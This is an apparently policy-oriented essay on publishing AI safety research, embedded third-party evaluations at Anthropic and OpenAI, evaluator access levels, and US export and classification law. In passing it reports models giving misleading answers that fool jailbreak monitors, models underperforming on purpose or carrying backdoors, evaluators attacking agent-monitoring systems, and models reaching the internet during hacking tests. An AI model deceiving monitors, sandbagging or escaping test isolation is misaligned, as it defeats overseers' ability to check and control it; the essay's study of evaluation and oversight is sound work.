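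Red-teaming results are harder to publish because the details can help attackers. Researchers can give the details to the affected developer, wait for a fix and then publish a general description. Other developers can use that description to look for the same weakness in their own models. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a finding that leading models can give misleading answers that fool every output-only jailbreak monitor tested. Any company that relies on such monitors can act on this finding without instructions for defeating them.

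### What companies keep to themselves

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former employees said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Six months is longer than OpenAI took to reproduce and explain emergent misalignment.

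*On closed-door AI safety research* recounts this report alongside statements from people at other companies. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to papers that drew attention to such risks. A lead researcher at Anthropic described staff as "generally very free to publish". These accounts show that companies hold back some safety research, but not how much of it matters.

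Companies may leave safety research unpublished because writing a paper takes time from other work, and a minor engineering improvement may not seem worth one. They also worry about helping attackers or competitors, particularly when a safety method would make a rival's model more capable. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution. The essay also speculates that a company might withhold safety methods so that it can comply with future regulation before its competitors, but it offers no direct evidence that an AI company has done this.

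Pressure to disclose more grew in 2026 as AI companies began to automate their own research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called on companies to publish how much research they delegate to AI, how often humans review it, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. Outsiders know little about this, and companies can often redact what evaluators write about it. IFP points out that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture and training in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how computing power and data affect performance.

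The main objections are that disclosure would help competitors and China. IFP replies that leading companies in both countries probably already know most of the general technical facts, though it accepts secrecy for new breakthroughs. It concedes that figures about a particular company may be commercially sensitive, but thinks the public interest in them outweighs this. IFP would leave this disclosure voluntary and legally require companies to disclose only incidents, the rules they train their models to follow, and how they manage risks.

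### Private sharing among developers

Companies can share safety research with each other privately as an alternative to publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, exists partly to help them do this. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. A company may tell its competitors about a problem it would not want to make public, and attackers are less likely to learn the details. For a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, private sharing is probably better than immediate publication.

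Private sharing between companies would be a poor replacement for publishing most other research. The public description of the agreement does not mention alignment methods, and the full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how binding it is. Google DeepMind could have privately warned Anthropic and OpenAI about the weaknesses of autoencoders, but academics would have gone on training them without knowing about those weaknesses. The developers of the Chinese open models that outside researchers now rely on, such as Alibaba's Qwen, did not sign the agreement.

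Publication restrictions would have hurt research on emergent misalignment more, because outsiders discovered it. Betley's team could have told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI might still have found an explanation. But Schreiber and Goldstein in Jerusalem, Li's group in Chicago and Rao's in Maryland would have had nothing to check, and the companies would have had only the original claims about shared directions and quick fixes.

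Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a compromise in which independent auditors review sensitive evidence confidentially and the authors publish a summary. If confidential review is impossible, the authors could still mention a claim but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. This would let a few more people check company research, but someone would have to choose them in advance. Many of the people who corrected the work on autoencoders and emergent misalignment were university researchers with no special access, and a company would have had little reason to invite them.

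## How third-party evaluators get access and what they may publish

The developer of a closed model decides who may test it more deeply than an ordinary customer can. The developer's terms affect which dangers evaluators can find and which findings the public can read. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each started letting a few outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators see far more than earlier ones did, but both companies can still have material removed from what the evaluators publish.

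### From agreement to report

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026. It will check how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the agreement in enough detail to show how an evaluation moves from contract to publication and where it could fail.

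Under the contract, OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment, but Transluce takes no payment. A company could abuse staff approval to keep out critics. The agreed scope can also leave problems unnoticed, since Transluce is reviewing alignment tests and would have no reason to notice if, say, the weights were easy to steal.

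OpenAI is giving the team several models, including at least one that it uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before answering). Until recently, evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of that version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

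According to one answer in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, evaluators had higher usage limits than customers but still faced caps. According to another, a company could not always avoid keeping records of evaluators' tests. If a developer trained a later model on such records, the model could pass the same tests without being any safer.

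Transluce will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Evaluators need such information to interpret their results. For example, Charnock and colleagues point out that when a model fails to answer a dangerous question, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may show whether it lacks the knowledge or was told to refuse. But OpenAI selects the material, so Transluce could miss a problem that appears only in tests it hasn't seen. Transluce can ask for more, and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined.

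Six weeks is generous by past standards. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only obvious problems. During a longer evaluation, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases could differ from the one the evaluators tested.

OpenAI will read Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The most serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests failed on such a model, the committee would receive the full findings, but the public would hear of the problem only if Transluce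 also found it in a released model.

### Three levels of access

In 2024, most outside audits of leading models still relied on black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need white-box access, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, proposed three levels that companies, evaluators and regulators could use to describe an evaluator's access. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

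| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including chains of thought, versions saved during training, a version without safety training, and the option to switch filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words | Reading and changing internal activity, training towards any goal the evaluator sets, full access to the filters |
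| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Methods of the internal tests, settings of the deployed system | Detailed contents of the training data, full reports and transcripts of internal tests |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

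More access reduces false negatives, cases where a model has a dangerous ability but the evaluator misses it. One cause is that some dangerous behavior is rare. If a model gives dangerous help in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 500 attempts has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of never seeing it. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is still about 5%. If the dangerous answer is short, an evaluator with Level 2 access may be able to read its probability directly instead of waiting for it to appear.

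Other abilities are common but hidden. Safety training may make a model refuse dangerous requests that a clever attacker could still get it to answer. Evaluators with Level 1 access can test a version without that training to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A model might also underperform on purpose, and fine-tuning can sometimes bring out the ability it held back. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, are even harder to find because an evaluator who can only send prompts would have to guess the trigger. Evaluators with Level 3 access can look for signs of a backdoor inside the model.

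The evidence for Level 3 access comes from open models. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests with planted flaws, internal tools never beat the best black-box tools, which is another reason for caution about Level 3. The argument for Level 2 is stronger. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer it now with little security risk, because evaluators can fine-tune a model and read its probabilities through an API.

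The levels are partly an attempt to interpret European rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. This may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to these three standards. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. For monitoring after release, signatories must also give outside evaluators the model version with the fewest safety measures and its chains of thought. The Code doesn't specify when an evaluator needs white-box access, though, and Charnock and colleagues accept that others could read it differently.

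### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's main outside evaluators are six METR employees, under an arrangement it announced in October 2026. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, although METR lacks those examiners' legal authority.

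Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions about it. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio and Accenture.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will look at training, testing and internal use, and at whether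 anyone could detect such attempts in a model's reasoning.

These arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. If an OpenAI employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because they reveal what evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

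By early December the criticism had become more specific. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

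Even on short visits, evaluators can find problems that they couldn't find through an API. In early 2026, METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and the employee found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which added a person from the non-profit Redwood Research, also turned up new vulnerabilities.

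### Rights to publish, redact and delay

Neither company can simply suppress an embedded evaluator's whole report, but they have different rights to remove material from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major publication from inside Anthropic, seems to have followed looser redaction terms than those Anthropic announced three weeks earlier. METR began the work in August, before Anthropic announced those terms, which may explain the difference.

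| | METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely | Results on released models only |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
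| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether the redactions were justified | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The right to comment on redactions is valuable because without it, readers could not tell a report with little evidence from one whose evidence the company had removed.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use at once, but less so for a finding that a company's safety tests are poor, since the company could release the model in the meantime. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the AI governance think tank GovAI and their co-authors, recommends continuous assessments with detailed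 reports at least every three months. A fixed schedule would make it harder for a company to put off bad news until after a launch.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment looked at whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

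METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

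Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals' work. This could be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would help every competitor, including careless ones. The redactions also suited Anthropic because it was about to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Readers who have not seen the evidence cannot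 tell how much each reason contributed.

Outsiders can check some of METR's assessment. Epoch AI publishes its index, so anyone can calculate how quickly released models have improved and compare the result with METR's. But outsiders cannot examine the interviews or Anthropic's internal records, so they have little basis for judging the 80% figure or choosing between the two explanations of the gap. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

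Redactions on this scale are unusual in METR's work. METR (2025) judged the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report to be justified on balance. In METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* noted. The subject probably explains the difference. Evidence that a model is safe can often be published without helping a rival, while evidence about faster research comes close to describing how to speed research up.

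The public learned from METR how the wording of Anthropic's public and private risk reports differed, which only someone who had read both could have pointed out. In the public report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under two but called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

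### Why developers limit access

Some of the limits have good security reasons. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and attackers could steal that knowledge from the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information.

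Testing can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations of their hacking skills. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, while the testing company Irregular had intended its tests to be isolated. But excluding outside evaluators would not have prevented the worst known case, the Hugging Face attack, because it came from OpenAI's own testing.

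Other concerns are commercial. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of these problems through measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person.

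Having evaluators work on site with company equipment also helps, because the data never has to leave the building. GovAI argues that embedded assessments therefore allow both deeper access and stronger security. They help much less with publication, because once METR publishes a company's research records, every competitor can read them.

### Access and independence

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could survive any AI company withdrawing money. But a company could still stop most of METR's work on closed models by withdrawing access. Even a government body can be left out of a test, as UK AISI was on one occasion.

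METR's record so far suggests that it has not softened its criticism for fear of losing access. Besides the November findings, a May review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. These cases are encouraging, but neither stopped a product launch. A finding that a company should not release a model in which it had invested billions would be a harder test for both the evaluator and the company.

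Independence also means that other people can repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. If METR misread Anthropic's records, no university group could find the mistake the way outsiders found problems with sparse autoencoders. A second evaluator could, but Anthropic would have to give it the same access.

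### Researchers without an agreement

Most external researchers have no agreement with a developer and test closed models as ordinary customers. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. A company may suspend a researcher's account for this, and some researchers also fear a lawsuit.

In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen (2024) describe how the image-generation company Midjourney banned Southen after he reported that its model could reproduce scenes from films. He opened a new account, reported more results and lost that account too. His subject was copyright, but someone who tested the same product for dangerous outputs could lose an account in the same way.

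Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue good-faith safety researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. To keep attackers from posing as researchers, a university or another trusted body could vouch for applicants, or the company could offer an appeal to independent reviewers. A company's promise not to sue would bind only that company, so a researcher could still face claims from others.

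By 2026, companies offered some of this protection for conventional security research. OpenAI welcomes good-faith hackers and rewards useful reports through a bug bounty programme, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the finder not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. Reports about AI safety go through separate channels. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues want a broader safe harbour that would cover all safety research in the public interest, including tests of whether a model deceives its users. Withholding details until a fix is ready also suits software bugs better than model behaviour, because changing a model's behaviour may take months of retraining and may not be possible.

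A safe harbour would not give researchers chains of thought, internal models or weights, so those who relied on it would still have less access than Level 1 provides. But they would not need a company to select them, approve their staff or read their reports before publication.

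## How classification and export law reach research

Unlike a company's terms, government restrictions can bind researchers who never agreed to them. The United States has five legal instruments that could keep research secret or limit who receives it. Most alignment papers currently fall outside all five, largely because of exclusions for published and academic work. Researchers can lose some of those exclusions by agreeing to certain contracts.

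| Instrument | Trigger | Whom it binds | Maximum prison term | Reach over a privately funded university paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | An official decides that disclosure could damage national security | People with clearance, and others who pass on defence secrets | 10 years for most leaks | None, unless the government owns or controls the information |
| Restricted Data (Atomic Energy Act) | The information concerns nuclear weapons or material | Anyone | Life, if the person meant to harm the United States or help another country | Full, but only on nuclear subjects |
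| Secrecy order (Invention Secrecy Act) | A patent application could harm national security if published | The applicant and others who know of the order | 2 years | Only if the team applies for a patent |
| Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | The item, destination, recipient or use requires a licence | Anyone who exports the item | 20 years | Only if the work falls outside the exclusions |
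| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | The work contains technical data about listed military items | Anyone who exports the data | 20 years | Only if the data is not already public and the work is not fundamental research |

### Classification and nuclear secrets

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The order also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Under the order, officials could not classify a professor's foundation-funded research on an open model.

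The professor's position changes if they take a government contract or a security clearance. People with access to the most sensitive material usually promise to submit their later writing for government review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim in that case that the book contained secrets. An alignment researcher who accepts a clearance to test models for the government could therefore face limits on publishing long after the project ends.

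Restricted Data is different because information can qualify without any link to the government. The Atomic Energy Act covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about the production of the material in them, from the moment anyone creates it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". This matters to one small part of red-teaming, because someone who tests whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might get an answer that counts as Restricted Data without having seen a government document.

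In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as the obvious precedent for classifying AI research. A similar law for AI would let officials control privately produced work, which they cannot do under the executive order on classification. Congress would have to pass that law, because the act covers only nuclear information.

Enforcement is also difficult. Mark and Scher point out that prosecuting a leak may force the government to confirm or reveal more secrets in court, so officials often use internal discipline instead. That discipline works on employees but not on a university researcher, who has no security clearance to revoke.

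### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret for up to a year, and can renew the order. An applicant who publishes anyway may lose the patent and face prosecution. The act covers private inventions, and their owners can ask for compensation.

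Alignment researchers can mostly avoid this risk by not applying for patents, or by publishing before they apply. US law lets inventors apply up to a year after publishing, though publishing first may lose them patent rights in other countries.

### Export licences, foreign colleagues and private letters

The EAR are the rules most likely to affect AI research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. To find out whether they need a licence, researchers have to check whether the regulations cover the item, whether it appears on the Commerce Control List, and whether its destination, recipient or use requires a licence. An unlisted item usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted organisation, or is intended for a prohibited use such as a weapons programme.

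The regulations cover physical goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If sending a file to China requires a licence, a professor in Boston also needs one to show it to a Chinese student there. US permanent residents and people granted asylum do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

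BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company a private letter. Several sections of the EAR let it tell a company that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk of, for example, military use. The company then needs a licence even if the Control List does not require one. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that it had received such a letter about selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, weeks before BIS published general rules. The June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic's models also came in a letter.

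BIS can issue these letters quickly and without public consultation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual statutory procedures for challenging an agency's decision in court, although a company can still argue that a letter violates the Constitution. Outside researchers may not learn of a letter until the company cuts off their access.

### Military technical data

The State Department runs a separate licensing system under ITAR for items on the US Munitions List and technical data about them. ITAR might cover a study of how to fool the targeting software in a particular missile, but it would not normally cover a general method for reading a language model's internal activity.

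At least one academic has gone to prison for violating ITAR. J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. He shared restricted data with graduate students from China and Iran, and in 2009 a court sentenced him to four years. The students worked on his own campus, but the project carried restrictions that an ordinary academic grant would not.

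### The exclusions for published and fundamental research

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) places unclassified information outside the EAR if it is "published", meaning that anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Information available on a free website, in a library or at an open conference counts as published. Researchers can also send an unpublished manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers if they intend to make it public once a journal accepts it.

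The other exclusion covers information from "fundamental research" that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion protects a project before it has a paper, when colleagues need to exchange half-finished code and failed results.

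The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that researchers don't need a licence to collaborate with organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, as long as the collaboration remains within fundamental research.

The EAR exclusion is not limited to universities, so a non-profit evaluator can use it too. ITAR's version covers only accredited US colleges and universities. An independent group working on military AI would have to rely on the separate exclusion for information already in the public domain.

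Much of this leniency comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985 to keep fundamental research as unrestricted as possible. If national security required control of federally funded research, agencies were to classify it instead of imposing vaguer limits. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001. But NSDD-189 applies to federally funded research and makes an exception for restrictions in statutes, and a later president could change it.

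Commerce can also narrow its own exclusions, and has done so twice for published material. Some published encryption software remains controlled unless its source code meets extra conditions. Files that a machine can use directly to make certain gun parts remain controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for AI weights would remove the protection researchers now have when they download or share open models. Commerce could make that exception without redefining research in general, but it would have to survive a constitutional challenge.

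### One paper under different grants

Suppose a professor and three students at a US university develop a new interpretability method. One student is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. The team uses an open-weight model and a foundation grant with no conditions, and plans to publish everything.

The team needs no export licence at any point. The model's weights are already published, so the student can work with them freely. The team's code and results come from fundamental research, so the student can also see those before publication. The team can send the draft to a reviewer in Germany and post the paper and code online.

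If a company or government agency funds the same project and wants to review the paper before publication, the effect depends on the wording of the grant.

| Condition in the grant | Fundamental-research exclusion |
|---|---|
| A short delay so that the funder can protect patent rights | Kept |
| A check only for confidential information that the funder supplied | Kept |
| A right for a company to remove or block any result | Lost while the restriction lasts |
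| A private funder's ban on foreign team members for security reasons | Probably lost |
| A general reminder about export law or the government's power to classify | Kept |
| A federal agency's right to refuse publication | Unavailable until the team satisfies the condition and is free to publish |

If the company can block any result, the team is no longer free to publish, and its unpublished method falls under the EAR. The student might not need a licence even then, because the Control List has no general entry for interpretability methods. But if BIS later listed the method or sent the university a letter about it, the professor could need a licence to show the student the team's own results. Once the company drops all its restrictions, the exclusion applies again, but that might not excuse an earlier unlicensed disclosure.

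The permitted check for confidential information preserves the exclusion for the team's results, but the exclusion doesn't cover controlled material that the company supplied. If the company sends unpublished details of a closed model, the professor has to find out whether the student may see them.

A government grant that requires approval before publication does not necessarily bring the research under the EAR. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included an official answer about a researcher whose Department of Energy grant had this requirement. According to the answer, the EAR did not apply to the paper, but publishing without approval could bring penalties under other laws. Under the current text, research that undergoes voluntary government review can also qualify for the exclusion if the researchers release it in line with the review.

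These details affect the evaluators who now work inside AI companies. Transluce would struggle to argue that its unpublishable results on OpenAI's internal-only models come from fundamental research. It has a better case for its findings on released models, but OpenAI's right to request redactions may go beyond the permitted check.

### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the Control List. The new entry, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of that threshold, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. The framework also extended US control to some weights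 produced abroad.

Published weights were exempt at any size. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests that one reason was the backlash against a California AI safety bill that had included open models. Because of the exemption, the framework posed little risk to researchers who used only open models. It could have affected an evaluator abroad who needed a copy of a closed model's weights, depending on the country and the available exceptions.

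A bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have gone much further, banning the export of AI models, including open ones, to China and their import from China. Just Security argues that controls on open models would defeat the purpose of open release by forcing developers to check who their users were. It also says models would still get through by theft or through middlemen. The import ban would also have cut researchers off from Chinese open models such as Qwen.

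The weights control made almost no practical difference. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. It formally did so on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the government had never enforced the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the deleted provisions.

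The November rule targets computing power instead. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Few academic projects use that much, but Chinese developers of open models do, so the rule could eventually reduce the number of open models available to external researchers.

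By December 2026, the Control List no longer had a special entry for model weights, but private letters could still restrict particular models. The administration also has an unpublished framework for reviewing new models. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A foreign government body such as UK AISI could lose access to models under terms it has not seen.

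### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are particularly hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. The closest precedent for a ban on dangerous research is a 1979 case against The Progressive, a political magazine that planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that such information could endanger life itself.

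The order lasted about six months. Then another newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. No higher court decided whether the judge had been right, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher describe the case as the only one to test born-secret research directly against the First Amendment. It shows that a judge may block a paper assembled from public material, and that such an order is useless once someone else publishes the same information.

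For AI research, Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the standard they take from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In September 2025, they thought this would be hard to show because AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power. The government can now cite the Hugging Face attack of 2026, but it would still have to connect the expected damage to a particular paper. That might be possible if the paper contained instructions that made a leading model help with a biological weapon, but it is hard to imagine for a paper on a new way to train probes.

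A licensing requirement for AI models would be easier to defend in court than a ban on papers. Mark and Scher argue that a licensing system could survive a legal challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. Courts would apply a less strict test to a system that did not depend on the content of speech. The Supreme Court has also accepted some restrictions based on predicted harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States.

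Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a case about encryption code in which an appeals court distinguished code that people read from code meant only for machines. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) also treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine. An essay in Lawfare adds that the government can regulate weights for what they enable, regardless of what they express. Another Lawfare essay argues instead that language models are pure speech because people make them out of expression.

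The argument against protecting weights seems stronger for a commercial product than for a research model. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models with planted flaws so that others could test their auditing results. Nobody reads the individual numbers, but the weights, like a dataset, are part of the evidence for a scientific claim. Mark and Scher themselves stress that the academic setting mattered in *Bernstein*. A court could therefore protect the release of a small research model without giving every company a right to publish its most powerful one.

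Vagle (October 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. This makes sense for research as well as litigation, because a deadline and a right of appeal would help a university whose application had stalled. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

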